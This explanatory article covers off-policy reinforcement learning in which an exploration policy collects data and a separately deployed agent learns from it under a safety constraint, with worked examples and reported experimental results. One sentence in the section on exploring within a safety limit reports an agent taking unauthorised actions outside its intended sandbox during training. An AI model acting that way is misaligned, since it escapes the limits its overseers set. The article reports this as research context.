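# Off-policy transfer from exploration policies to deployed safe agents

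## Exploration, deployment and learning from another policy's data

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. To find out which actions earn more reward, it has to try some whose results it cannot yet predict, and some of those trials go wrong. Mistakes that are harmless in a video game may cause irreversible harm on a public road or in a hospital.

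One approach is to use two policies, or rules for choosing actions. The *explorer* gathers varied experience, often in a simulator or on a closed test site, and never goes into service. The *deployed agent* learns from the explorer's records, a step called off-policy transfer, and then acts in real use, where it must meet a safety requirement. Most of what can go wrong with this method arises because the deployed agent learns from decisions it did not make, including some it should never make.

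### Policies, values and recorded data

The usual model of the agent's surroundings is the Markov decision process. At each time step $t$, the environment is in a state $s_t$ and the agent takes an action $a_t$. The environment then returns a reward $r_t$ and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on $s_t$ and $a_t$. For a robot arm, the state might be its joint angles and the action a set of torques. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word).

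A policy $\pi$ gives each action $a$ a probability $\pi(a|s)$ in each state $s$. A greedy policy always takes the action with the highest estimated value. An $\varepsilon$-greedy policy, one of the simplest ways to explore, picks an action uniformly at random with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise acts greedily.

How good an action is depends on what follows it. The value function

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r_t \;\Big|\; s_0=s,\ a_0=a\Big]$$

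is the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Nobody hands the agent this function, so it learns an estimate, known as a critic, which can be badly wrong about actions that are rare in its data.

The *target policy* $\pi$ is the policy being trained. The *behaviour policy* $\mu$ is the rule that chose the actions in the data. If a human supervisor replaces one action in fifty, those replacements are part of $\mu$ too. In *Safe and efficient off-policy reinforcement learning*, Munos, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2016) make the standard distinction that learning is on-policy when $\mu = \pi$ and off-policy otherwise. Many systems are off-policy even without a separate exploration policy, because they store past transitions in a replay buffer and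 reuse them after the policy that produced them has changed.

Off-policy data overrepresent the actions that the exploration policy $\mu$ takes more often than the target policy $\pi$, and underrepresent those that $\pi$ takes more often. The basic correction weights each recorded action by the importance ratio, $\pi(a|s)/\mu(a|s)$. For example, an $\varepsilon$-greedy explorer with four actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ takes its preferred action with probability 0.925 (0.9 plus a quarter of 0.1) and each of the others with probability 0.025. If the target policy always takes the preferred action, the ratio is $1/0.925$, about 1.08, for that action and zero for the other three. Ratios multiply along an episode. Over 13 steps, an episode made up entirely of preferred actions gets a weight of about 2.8, and all other episodes, roughly 64% of the total, get a weight of zero. When the policies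 differ more, the products vary much more, and clipping them to a fixed range reduces the variance of the estimate but introduces bias.

Reweighting the data cannot make up for states and actions that are missing from it. Coverage is the condition that the data contain the states and actions the target policy will reach; in symbols, $\mu(a|s) > 0$ wherever $\pi(a|s) > 0$. An $\varepsilon$-greedy explorer meets this condition in theory in every state it visits, but a finite data set may still lack an important action. Coverage also conflicts with caution, because an explorer that stays well away from every hazard collects no evidence of where the hazards begin.

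### The constrained decision problem

A designer could try to write safety into the reward, by subtracting a penalty for each unsafe event. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object that no formula converts a required level of safety into the right size of penalty before training begins. With too small a penalty the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and with too large a one it may learn nothing at all. They favour the constrained Markov decision process, which adds a separate cost signal $c_t$ and sets a ceiling on it:

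$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le d .$$

Here $J_r(\pi)$ and $J_c(\pi)$ are the expected total reward and cost under $\pi$, both usually discounted by $\gamma$, and $d$ is the cost limit, which people choose. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) formulates the problem this way and allows several costs, each with its own limit. *CSPO* (2026), an algorithm for solving the problem, uses the same formulation.

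The limit applies to average cost. Suppose a fall has a cost of 1, everything else has a cost of 0, and an episode ends at the first fall. Without discounting, $J_c$ is then the probability of falling in an episode, and $d = 0.01$ allows an average of one fall per hundred episodes. Where that is too lax, Ray and colleagues list stricter versions: a cap on the probability that total cost exceeds some amount, a cap on the average cost over the worst fraction of outcomes, or a separate constraint in every state. *SafeAdapt* (2026) uses no averages and counts a policy as safe only if it picks a safe action in every state where an unsafe one is available.

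Critics often object that this only moves the problem, since a designer can get the cost signal wrong as easily as the reward. Ray and colleagues reply that people can teach an agent costs by the same methods they use to teach it rewards. They also conjecture that costs transfer better between tasks than rewards do. For example, a rule against striking a human applies whatever the robot is building. That seems plausible for physical contact but less obvious for harms that depend on context.

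The constraint $J_c(\pi)\le d$ applies only to $\pi$, the policy that training produces, and not to $\mu$, the policy that gathered the data. A designer who also wants the explorer to respect a limit has to impose that limit separately.

### Three requirements under one word

Papers in this field call a method "safe" for three different reasons, and a method can satisfy one of them while failing the others.

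An agent should cause no harm while it collects the data it learns from. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a suite of small test environments, includes an island on which a robot must reach a goal without touching the water, even during learning. Two standard algorithms, Rainbow (off-policy) and A2C (on-policy), both solved the task, but both stepped into the water more than 100 times while learning. Neither was designed to use the safety signal, so the result describes ordinary reinforcement learning and doesn't show how well constrained methods can do. In a larger task, from *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), an algorithm that trained in the real environment spent roughly 50,000 steps on grass, the unsafe area, before it reached its best performance. Methods that trained inside a learned simulator spent none, although the simulator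 itself must learn from real recordings, which a person or another policy has to collect.

The deployed agent must also stay within the limit, however its data were collected. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, allow for both requirements when they define the field as respecting constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". Harmless learning does not guarantee a harmless agent. Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, make this point about offline learning, where the algorithm learns from a fixed data set and never acts. Such training cannot hurt anyone, yet the resulting policies are often unsafe or far too cautious. When they gave such policies a target for total cost, some exceeded it and others stayed needlessly far below it. Online learning does not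 guarantee a safe agent either. *ProSh* (2025) notes that traditional Lagrangian methods, which adjust the weight on cost during training, move towards a safe policy but offer no formal guarantee for the training period or the final policy.

The remaining usage of "safe" concerns convergence rather than harm. Munos and colleagues call an off-policy algorithm safe if its value estimates converge to the correct ones however far apart $\mu$ and $\pi$ are, and *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Systems with Large Action Spaces* (2018) uses the term the same way. Convergence is useful, but it only ensures an accurate estimate of the target policy's value. Accurately estimating how much reward a reckless driver collects does not protect pedestrians. From here on, "convergence" refers to this property and "safe" refers to harm.

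Ray and colleagues recommend evaluating agents by the final policy's reward, the final policy's cost, and the average cost over all of training. If the explorer works in a simulator, a high training cost may be acceptable, and the safety case then depends entirely on the final policy's cost.

### Walking along a cliff

*Cliff Walking*, a standard teaching problem, shows how these requirements can differ. In Gymnasium's version, the agent starts in the bottom left corner of a grid with four rows and twelve columns and must reach the bottom right corner. The ten cells between these corners are a cliff, and stepping into it sends the agent back to the start. In the usual scoring, the agent loses one point for each step and 100 for a fall. The shortest route goes up one cell, along the edge of the cliff and down again, which takes 13 steps. The route along the top row takes 17.

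Two classic algorithms learn different routes from the same kind of experience. Both keep a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$ and, after each move from $s$ to $s'$, nudge one entry a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards a new target:

$$\text{Q-learning:}\quad Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big]$$

$$\text{SARSA:}\quad Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big]$$

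In SARSA (state, action, reward, state, action), $a'$ is the action the agent takes next, even if that action is random. Q-learning uses the best available action instead, whatever the agent does next. This makes Q-learning off-policy, since its target policy is greedy while its behaviour policy explores. SARSA is on-policy, and with a fixed $\varepsilon$ it converges to the value of the exploring policy, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains.

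Q-learning learns the path along the edge, which is the best route for an agent that never slips. SARSA learns a longer path further from the drop. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) found the same difference in its own cliff world with 30% random moves.

The risk is easy to work out. On the edge path there are 11 steps at which one wrong move is fatal: the start cell, where a step to the right goes over, and the ten cells above the cliff, where a step down does. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ a random move comes up one time in ten and picks the fatal direction one time in four, a chance of 0.025 per step. The probability of at least one fall is

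$$1 - 0.975^{11} \approx 0.24,$$

ignoring the small detours that harmless random moves cause. That comes to about 0.32 falls for every completed crossing, or some 32 points, against four extra points for walking along the top row. For an agent that goes on slipping, SARSA has the better route. Some risk remains even so, because every route leaves from the start cell and its 2.5% chance of a fall.

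With exploration switched off, the edge path never ends in a fall, and it is four steps shorter than the path along the top row. This is a small example of off-policy transfer: the exploring agent fell repeatedly, and the algorithm used its records to learn a policy that does not fall. Q-learning converges here provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state, but it does not collect data safely. Whether the deployed agent is safe depends on how it picks its actions, which the table of values does not specify.

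The learned policy is safe only if it is deployed without the random moves that training taught it to ignore. If 1% of moves are random, an agent on the edge path falls on about 2.7% of crossings, which makes at least one fall in a hundred crossings about 94% likely. The same table satisfies a cost limit of $d = 0.01$ per crossing at $\varepsilon = 0$ but breaks it at $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Exploration is commonly switched off for evaluation, according to the neuroscience introduction, and *SafeAdapt* defines a policy as safe if its deterministic, greedy deployment is safe. A safety result obtained this way does not carry over to a deployed agent that still picks some actions at random, as language models commonly do when they sample words.

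Q-learning accounts for environmental noise present during training, but not for randomness in its own future choices. If the ground had been slippery during training, the slips would have shown up in the recorded next states $s'$, and Q-learning would also have moved away from the edge. Noise that first appears in deployment, such as a worn motor that sometimes turns the wrong way, is missing from the data. SARSA would account for it only by luck, if its own random moves happened to resemble the fault.

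*AI Safety Gridworlds* reproduced the effect with neural networks. In one environment, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a gold coin. It can earn 5 more by drinking a flask of whisky on the way, but 90% of its moves are then exploratory. Rainbow, which learns off-policy, drank the whisky because it estimated the value of drinking as if it would then walk straight to the gold. The same network with SARSA's update rule learned to walk around the flask.

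Safety does not require on-policy learning. Q-learning goes wrong in the cliff example because its target policy is greedy, but an off-policy algorithm can use a different target policy. If the deployed agent will make 1% of its moves at random, the designer can replace the maximum in the update with an average over the actions that agent would take, including the random ones. The explorer can then take as many risks as before, and the estimates will still account for the deployed agent's random moves. This requires the designer to know, before training, how the deployed agent will choose its actions.

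## Choosing how to separate the explorer from the deployed agent

A common way to make an agent explore deliberately is to pay it for novelty. The agent receives the task reward plus a bonus,

$$r_t + \lambda b_t, \qquad\text{for example}\qquad b_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(s_t)}},$$

where $N(s_t)$ counts its visits to the state $s_t$ and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the bonus. In large environments, where an agent rarely sees exactly the same state twice, designers replace the count with a learned measure of surprise. In random network distillation (RND), one neural network learns to predict the outputs of a second network with fixed random weights, and its error is large on unfamiliar states. In theory the bonus fades as the environment becomes familiar, so a single policy could explore first and do its task well later.

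In practice the bonus fades too slowly. With the formula above, halving it takes four times as many visits. *Offline Pretraining for Online RL* (Mark, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows this in a small world where a wall stands between the agent and a goal worth 1 point. The agent was given recordings of a long route over the wall, although a shorter one goes under it. Without a bonus, the agent kept to the long route. With a count bonus of weight 5, it found the short one, but an action it had tried 25 times still earned a bonus of about 1 point, as much as the goal. The best policy for the combined reward did not head for the goal at all. In two larger simulated tasks, the RND bonus never fell to zero during training, and in one of them, a maze for a four-legged robot, it rose.

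A novelty bonus can keep an agent exploring even when it starts with good data. In *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Whitney, Bloesch and colleagues (2021) started agents in a 40-by-40 grid with 20 episodes of data from a skilled policy. A deep version of Q-learning quickly learned the best route, while the agent with a novelty bonus went on exploring, and did so inefficiently. Such an agent tends to find the most novel state and stay there for the rest of the episode, because its policy changes too slowly to keep up with the bonus.

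An exploration bonus biases a careful agent toward danger, because dangerous states are among those it has seen least and so carry the largest bonuses. A designer could compensate by giving the safety penalty more weight, but would have to keep adjusting that weight as the bonus changed.

### Two policies learning from one buffer

The idea of separate exploration is at least two decades old. Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, trace it to E³, an algorithm by Kearns and Singh (2002) that chooses explicitly between exploring and exploiting. Jin and colleagues (2020) proved that in small finite problems, exploring first without any reward can collect enough data to plan well afterwards. The deep-learning versions that followed differ mainly in which reward each policy receives and which policy acts.

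Whitney and colleagues' method, DEEP (Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies), trains two policies from one replay buffer. The task policy, which is the one to deploy, learns from the task reward alone. The explorer learns from the bonus alone, with its own critic, so it can change quickly without disturbing the task policy. DEEP also recalculates each bonus when it reuses a transition, since a state that was new when the agent recorded it may be familiar by then. Both policies have a say in each action:

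$$\mu(a|s) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{task}}(a|s)\,\pi_{\text{explore}}(a|s).$$

The agent approximates this product by sampling several actions from the task policy and picking one of them, with probabilities proportional to those the explorer assigns. It therefore seldom takes an action that the task policy would almost never take.

Whitney and colleagues compared DEEP with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that explores by keeping its actions fairly random, and with SAC plus a novelty bonus. They ran eight random seeds on four simulated control tasks and a harder version of each, with rare rewards and fewer helpful starting positions. On the original tasks, DEEP matched SAC or did slightly better, while the bonus clearly hurt SAC on two of the four. On the harder versions, DEEP learned fastest, and the bonus helped SAC on two and hurt it on two. A variant with separate critics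 but a single policy, trained on the sum of their estimates, never beat SAC with the bonus, so splitting the critics was evidently not enough without also splitting the policies.

DEEP did worse than SAC in a corridor with a tiny goal close to the start, because SAC's random movements found the goal sooner. The way DEEP selects actions also brings back the conflict between caution and coverage, because a task policy that has learned to avoid a hazard stops proposing the actions that lead there.

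In *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration*, Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues (2022) train two policies, but only the explorer collects the training data. The explorer learns from the task reward plus an exploration bonus. The exploiter, which is the policy they evaluate, learns from the explorer's data using only the task reward. They built the exploiter both as an actor-critic (a policy with a critic that guides its updates), which weights the data by importance ratios, and as a deep Q-learning agent, which uses no ratios.

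Their DeepSea task is a grid of $N$ rows in which the agent drops one row per step and reaches the goal only by moving right every time. Each move to the right carries a small penalty, so the immediate reward favors moving left. At $N=24$, a random policy would succeed about once in 17 million episodes, but training lasted only 100,000. In their other task, Hallway, the agent earns the most by stopping at a goal partway along a corridor, but a novelty bonus rewards it for continuing past the goal.

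The exploiter was less sensitive to the bonus weight $\lambda$. In the ten-row DeepSea, the Q-learning version and one of the two actor-critic versions came close to the best possible return for almost every $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 100. In some harder tasks, the actor-critic exploiters reached high returns in up to 40% fewer episodes than the best single policy. Returns averaged over all of training were more mixed. At $N=24$ the best exploiter averaged 0.63 and the best single policy 0.53, but at $N=20$ the single policy averaged 0.74 and the exploiter 0.42. The Q-learning exploiter did well in DeepSea but failed in Hallway, where most of its averages were below zero.

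Schäfer and colleagues also found that the exploiter's returns varied widely between runs and sometimes dropped sharply during training. They attribute this to divergence between the two policies. In the 14-row DeepSea, the importance ratios became unstable around the time of some of the drops, and clipping them with Munos and colleagues' Retrace method made little difference. That evidence is only a correlation, but two further experiments support the explanation.

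Training the explorer on the bonus alone moved the policies further apart. The exploiter still solved the ten-row DeepSea, although its explorer never earned high returns, but it did worse in the more difficult Hallway task. Adding a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ, kept the policies close together and reduced the variation in returns in both tasks.

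The penalty can apply to either policy, and the choice affects safety. Penalising the deployed agent pulls it towards the explorer's behaviour, including its unsafe behaviour. Penalising the explorer leaves the deployed agent unconstrained by the penalty but makes the data less varied. Schäfer and colleagues tested each option and a combination of the two, but in tasks without a safety cost, so their results do not show which is better when the explorer behaves dangerously.

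### Letting the deployed agent gather some of the data

If learning only from another policy's behaviour causes problems, the deployed agent can collect part of the data itself. *Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde* (Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2021) proposes doing this with two policies, each with its own buffer. Dr Jekyll pursues only the task reward, and Mr Hyde pursues only a novelty bonus. One of them controls each whole episode, which is then stored in that policy's buffer. Both policies learn from both buffers, and the designer sets what share of the updates comes from Hyde's.

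Their argument for mixing starts from a weakness of standard policy-gradient methods, which update a policy most in the states it visits most. A policy that has settled on a mediocre route gets little practice at planning elsewhere, even if its critic knows about something better. Laroche and Tachet des Combes prove that, with a finite number of states and exactly known values, the policy reaches the optimum if and only if

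$$\sum_t \eta_t\, d_t(s) = \infty \quad\text{for every state } s,$$

where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate and $d_t(s)$ is the weight of state $s$ in the update at time $t$. Roughly, learning must never fade out anywhere. Drawing a constant share of updates from Hyde's buffer achieves this, as long as Hyde keeps visiting every state.

One test used a chain of states in which the agent can stop at any point for a small reward or continue to the end for 1 point. With exact values, updates from the agent's own states alone failed on a 15-state chain even when stopping immediately was worth only 10% as much as continuing. An even mixture of those updates and updates spread over all states solved a 25-state chain where stopping immediately was worth 95% as much. In randomly generated problems, where exploration was easy, updates from the agent's own states often stalled at about 99% of the best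 return, while updates spread over all states slowed learning. The mixture did better than either alone.

When the agents had to learn the values from experience, every version of Jekyll and Hyde solved a ten-state chain. A single policy with a strong exploration bonus also solved it, but the bonus made it explore too much in the random problems. Laroche and Tachet des Combes also built a neural-network version and tested it in a small grid of four rooms, with ten seeds. This version reached the maximum score of 90, while SAC and deep Q-learning did not, with or without an RND bonus. They call this a proof of concept, and their theorem does not cover neural networks.

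Griesbach and D'Eramo (2025) mix the two policies within each episode of a control task. In *Learning to Explore in Diverse Reward Settings via Temporal-Difference-Error Maximization*, they reward the explorer for finding transitions on which the task policy's critic makes large errors. They name the distance between the policies as one of three causes of instability. To reduce it, they have each policy propose an action at every step, and the agent chooses between the two based on how much higher each policy's critic rates its own policy's action than the other. If the task policy's critic rates the task policy's action 2 points above the explorer's, and the explorer's critic rates both equally, the agent takes the task policy's action about 88% of the time. The resulting data contain states between the two policies' usual routes.

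Their other two changes deal with the explorer's reward. An explorer rewarded for the sum of errors along an episode has a reason to avoid finishing it, so theirs seeks the single largest error instead. It also receives a summary of the task critic, because its reward changes whenever that critic learns. Added to SAC, the method performed well without retuning on frequent rewards, rare rewards and rewards that discourage exploration. The tests used 20 seeds per task but compared the method only with the algorithms it extends, so they do not show how it ranks against the older designs.

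Mixing has a practical cost for safety, since the deployed agent has to act during training, before anyone has shown that it is safe.

### Retraining when exploration is over

A designer can also train the deployed agent after exploration ends. Mark and colleagues call this approach OOO, for offline-to-online-to-offline. An explorer first learns from any existing recordings and then acts in the environment, with a novelty bonus in both stages. When the interaction budget runs out, a new policy trains from scratch on all the data, using only the task reward. It shares no weights or critics with the explorer, and its algorithm is pessimistic, meaning that it avoids relying on high value estimates for actions the data do not support.

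Mark and colleagues added this retraining step to several existing algorithms. On six simulated tasks with a robot hand and a kitchen robot, it raised the average score of IQL, an offline algorithm, from 66.7 to 84.3 (26.4%). For Cal-QL, a stronger algorithm given fewer interactions, the average rose from 65.6 to 75 (14.3%), although two of the six scores fell. The gains were larger where exploration was harder. On two locomotion tasks with rare rewards and no earlier recordings, an explorer with an RND bonus reached the goal 27.5% of the time on average, and the retrained policy reached it 73% of the time. In some runs, a policy trained on the explorer's data reached the goal even though the explorer's policy failed to reach it at all.

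Retraining from scratch can by itself improve a neural network, because networks tend to overfit their earliest data. To test whether this explained OOO's gain, Mark and colleagues retrained from scratch with the bonus still in the reward. This did much worse than OOO, so most of the gain came from removing the bonus. Pessimism also mattered. In two of the tasks, they retrained on the same data with TD3, a standard off-policy algorithm, but its value estimates exploded and it learned nothing useful.

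Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, had found the opposite. They let explorers collect a million transitions in each environment with no task reward, calculated the rewards afterwards, and trained policies on the result. Plain TD3 usually beat three algorithms designed for offline learning. The findings probably differ because Yarats and colleagues collected data purely for variety, in environments that a million transitions covered fairly well, while Mark and colleagues' environments were too large for that. A designer who cannot show that the data cover the deployed agent's likely actions should therefore retrain pessimistically.

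Calculating rewards after exploration also lets the same data serve more than one task. One set of recordings of a simulated two-legged walker was enough to train policies that nearly solved both standing and walking. Researchers could add or correct a safety cost in the same way, provided the recordings show what went wrong. When Yarats and colleagues mixed exploratory data with recordings from an agent trained on a different task, 25% exploratory data worked nearly as well as 100%. More exploration can also hurt. Their explorers moved a robot arm into useless positions outside its workspace, and purely random actions gave better data for its reaching task.

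Retraining can waste the explorer's rarest successes. In their hardest tasks, Mark and colleagues sampled rewarded transitions more often to stop the rest of the data from outweighing them. When outcomes are partly random, this can make an action look better than it is, because one that succeeds half the time may appear in the sample with more successes than failures. *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies a related weakness in IQL, whose cautious way of learning values reduces the influence of rare, high-return data. Its method instead uses the critic to rank candidate actions, separately from training the policy that proposes them. With IQL's critic, this raised average success rates by 38.4% in navigation, 13.9% in manipulation and 202.2% in logical-reasoning tasks, relative to IQL alone.

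Mhammedi and Cohan go further and train no explorer. Their program runs many copies of a simulator with random actions, for 3 to 20 steps at a time. It picks the copy with the most reward, breaking ties in favour of the least familiar state, and restarts every failed copy from there. If every copy fails, it goes back to earlier states and tries again. It keeps the sequence of states that led to success and discards the actions. A policy then learns by starting near the end of that sequence, and starts from progressively earlier points as it improves. Because this policy practises with its own actions, it doesn't need to correct for an explorer's decisions.

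The search needed about a tenth as many interactions as standard bonus methods on hard exploration tasks. The final policies set records among methods without game-specific knowledge on three Atari games known for rare rewards. They also solved robot-hand and maze tasks from camera images. The search has to reset the environment to any earlier state, which is possible in a simulator but generally not with a physical robot. It also drops failed attempts from its tree, so learning a safety cost from them requires storing them separately.

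Language-model developers have begun to use the same split. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) reports that a more varied explorer generally did not harm the model that learned from it.

### Putting only one policy under the constraint

The designs above separate novelty from reward, and their authors tested them without a safety limit. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Correction from Baseline*, separate reward from safety instead. Their baseline agent $\pi_B$ pursues reward with no constraint. Their safe agent $\pi_S$ never sees the reward and solves

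$$\min_{\pi_S}\; D(\pi_S \,\|\, \pi_B) \quad\text{subject to a limit on unsafe steps},$$

where $D$ measures the difference between the two policies' actions. The idea is that a safe robot usually does what an unsafe one would do, except in a few dangerous situations.

The two agents share a replay buffer, and a coin toss at each step decides which of them acts. The weight on safety starts at zero, so the safe agent first copies the baseline's skills. The weight then grows while the safe agent exceeds the limit.

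In the first test, a simulated four-legged robot earned reward for running but had to stay below 1.5 metres per second and within a marked track. The limit allowed unsafe behaviour in 5% of steps, or about 25 steps per 500-step episode. The baseline broke the rules at almost every step. After 500,000 interactions, the safe agent earned a return of 898 with an average cost of 1.77. *Constrained Policy Optimization* and two similar methods needed 10 million interactions to finish learning and earned slightly higher returns, between 915 and 944, at costs between 2.15 and 2.71. All of these costs are far below the limit, so the advantage of the dual-agent design was faster learning.

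In the second test, a robot arm had to push a cube to a target without hitting an obstacle. The baseline was a fixed, pretrained policy. The safe agent succeeded in about 80% of attempts. Existing safe algorithms never succeeded when trained from scratch, and stayed below 30% when they started from a copy of the baseline. Adding a safety filter to the baseline gave about 50%. Each result in the two tests used three seeds.

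Zhang and colleagues aim for a safe final policy, not for safe training. In the running task, half the training actions came from an agent that broke the rules almost constantly. They also note that staying close to the baseline is not the same as earning the most reward within the limit. The gap was small for the running robot, but it could be large where the safe solution is a completely different route, because imitation would keep pulling the agent back towards the dangerous one.

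### Which design to use

These choices can be combined. For example, two policies can share a buffer during exploration, and a third can then train from scratch on all the data they collected.

| Choice | When it fits | Main risk | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share one buffer and train both policies together | The explorer stays fairly close to the task, and the deployed agent has to be usable early | The policies drift apart and the deployed agent becomes unstable | Whitney and colleagues; Schäfer and colleagues |
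| Mix in the deployed agent's own data | It can act without doing harm, for example in a simulator | An unfinished agent has to act | Laroche and Tachet des Combes; Griesbach and D'Eramo |
| Keep separate buffers | The designer wants to set the proportion of exploratory data | The explorer may miss important states; the neural-network test covers one small environment | Laroche and Tachet des Combes |
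| Retrain from scratch on all data | The bonus is still large when exploration ends, and computing is cheaper than new data | Without pessimism, gaps in the data can ruin the value estimates | Mark and colleagues; Yarats and colleagues |
| Keep the explorer's states and relearn the actions | A simulator can return to any earlier state | The method discards failures that a cost critic would need | Mhammedi and Cohan |
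| Let a safe agent imitate an unconstrained one through a shared buffer | Safe and unsafe behaviour differ in only a few situations | Training is unsafe, and imitation may rule out a better safe route | Zhang and colleagues |

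## Exploring within a safety limit

None of the designs above limits the harm an explorer may do while it gathers data. In a simulator, the explorer needs no limit because a crash wastes some computing time and its recording helps train a cost critic. On a public road, in a hospital or on a live computer system, the explorer's mistakes do real damage, so it needs its own limit. The designer has to decide which case applies before choosing an algorithm.

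Agents cannot always train in a simulator. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) name driving in mixed traffic and giving healthcare advice as tasks in which agents must collect data in the real world. Language-model agents can practise on copies of websites and servers, but they can explore recklessly there only if nothing gets out of the sandbox. The agent in *Let It Flow* (2025) took unauthorised actions outside its intended sandbox during reinforcement learning.

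### A safe policy can come from unsafe data

In off-policy training, the exploration policy can exceed a safety limit that applies only to the target policy. One reason to allow this is that cautious exploration can produce a bad policy. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) shows how this happens in a small maze. A short path leads past a guard who is rarely there but very costly to meet. A long path has a fixed cost within the limit. An algorithm that limits the average cost of the worst outcomes should take the long path, but when the guard appeared rarely enough, it took neither path and never reached the goal. McCarthy and colleagues reason that the algorithm overestimated the long path's cost and therefore explored too cautiously.

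Their own algorithm, ORAC (Optimistic Risk-averse Actor Critic), adds a separate explorer that picks actions to maximise

$$\hat Q_r^{\text{high}}(s,a) - w\,\hat Q_c^{\text{low}}(s,a).$$

Here $\hat Q_r^{\text{high}}$ is a deliberately high estimate of future reward and $\hat Q_c^{\text{low}}$ is a deliberately low estimate of future cost. Both are computed from several critics, and they lie further from the critics' average where the critics disagree more. The weight $w$ rises when the estimated cost is above the limit and falls when it is below.

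With this explorer, ORAC found the long path. But because the explorer uses a low cost estimate, it treats a danger as mild when the critics' estimates of it differ. ORAC is meant to produce a safe policy at deployment and does not guarantee safe exploration.

### How COX-Q limits its explorer

Li and colleagues designed COX-Q (Constrained Optimistic eXploration Q-learning) to keep this optimism but apply the cost limit $d$ to data collection too. The target policy draws each action from a normal distribution with mean $m_T$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The explorer uses the same spread around a shifted mean:

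$$m_E = m_T + \eta\,\Sigma g, \qquad 0 \le \eta \le \eta_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g^\top \Sigma g}} .$$

The vector $g$ sets the direction of the shift and $\eta$ sets its length. Limiting the length keeps the KL divergence between the two policies at or below $\delta$. For a one-dimensional action and $\delta = 0.5$, the largest possible shift is one standard deviation.

If the estimated cost is below the limit $d$, COX-Q explores in the direction $g_r$, the gradient of the high reward estimate, although the published pseudocode also subtracts a cost term here. If the estimated cost is above $d$, COX-Q starts from $g_r - w g_c$, where $g_c$ is the gradient of the low cost estimate. This direction can still increase the cost if the reward gradient is steep, so COX-Q replaces it with the nearest direction that neither lowers the reward estimate nor raises the cost estimate.

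For example, suppose a car is over its safety limit. Each unit of acceleration adds 3 points of estimated reward and 1 point of cost, while each unit of left steering adds 1 point of reward and no cost. With $w = 1$ and the same spread in both actions, the compromise is two parts acceleration to one part steering, which still raises the cost. COX-Q drops the acceleration and keeps the steering.

The length of the shift depends on the remaining budget, $r = d - \hat Q_c$, which uses the critics' average cost estimate instead of the low one. If $s$ is the rate at which that estimate rises as $\eta$ grows, then

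$$\eta^* = \begin{cases} \eta_{\max} & \text{if } s < 0,\\ \min(\eta_{\max},\, r/s) & \text{if } s > 0 \text{ and } r \ge 0,\\ 0 & \text{if } s > 0 \text{ and } r < 0. \end{cases}$$

With a limit of 10, an estimated cost of 8 and $s = 4$, the explorer stops at $\eta = 0.5$ even if the KL cap would allow $\eta = 2$. Once the estimated cost reaches the limit, the explorer shifts only in directions that reduce that cost. Otherwise it acts exactly like the target policy, which may still be dangerous because the target policy can exceed the limit early in training.

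Near the best action, the gradient shrinks and its sign keeps flipping, so the explorer jumps from side to side. To control this, COX-Q also adjusts $\delta$ from the average cost of recent transitions. The cap shrinks when that cost is above the limit and grows again, up to a maximum, when it is below. (The printed formula has the opposite sign, apparently by mistake.)

Li and colleagues tested the full method on simulated robots with a speed limit, using ten seeds. Steering exploration with either ORAC's rule or COX-Q's raised the safety cost during data collection, but COX-Q's rule kept that cost within its limit for most of training.

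### Driving tests

The harder test used SMARTS, a traffic simulator. A collision, leaving the road or a serious traffic violation had a cost of 10, and the cost limit was 0.01 per episode. Li and colleagues trained each algorithm for 512,000 steps with a single random seed, then tested it in 2,000 runs per scenario. TQC-ORAC combines ORAC's exploration rule with COX-Q's type of critic. CAL is an off-policy algorithm that uses cautious cost estimates and does not steer exploration.

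| Scenario | Count | CAL | TQC-ORAC | COX-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-junction | Test collisions | 36 | 28 | 21 |
| | Test timeouts | 17 | 86 | 5 |
| | Unsafe events in collection | 1,675 | 3,837 | 1,794 |
| Intersection | Test collisions | 23 | 18 | 12 |
| | Test timeouts | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| | Unsafe events in collection | 739 | 3,589 | 1,123 |
| Overtaking | Test collisions | 186 | 97 | 99 |
| | Test timeouts | 1 | 887 | 0 |
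| | Unsafe events in collection | 1,544 | 3,215 | 1,665 |

The collection counts leave out the first 5,120 steps and cover collisions and leaving the road.

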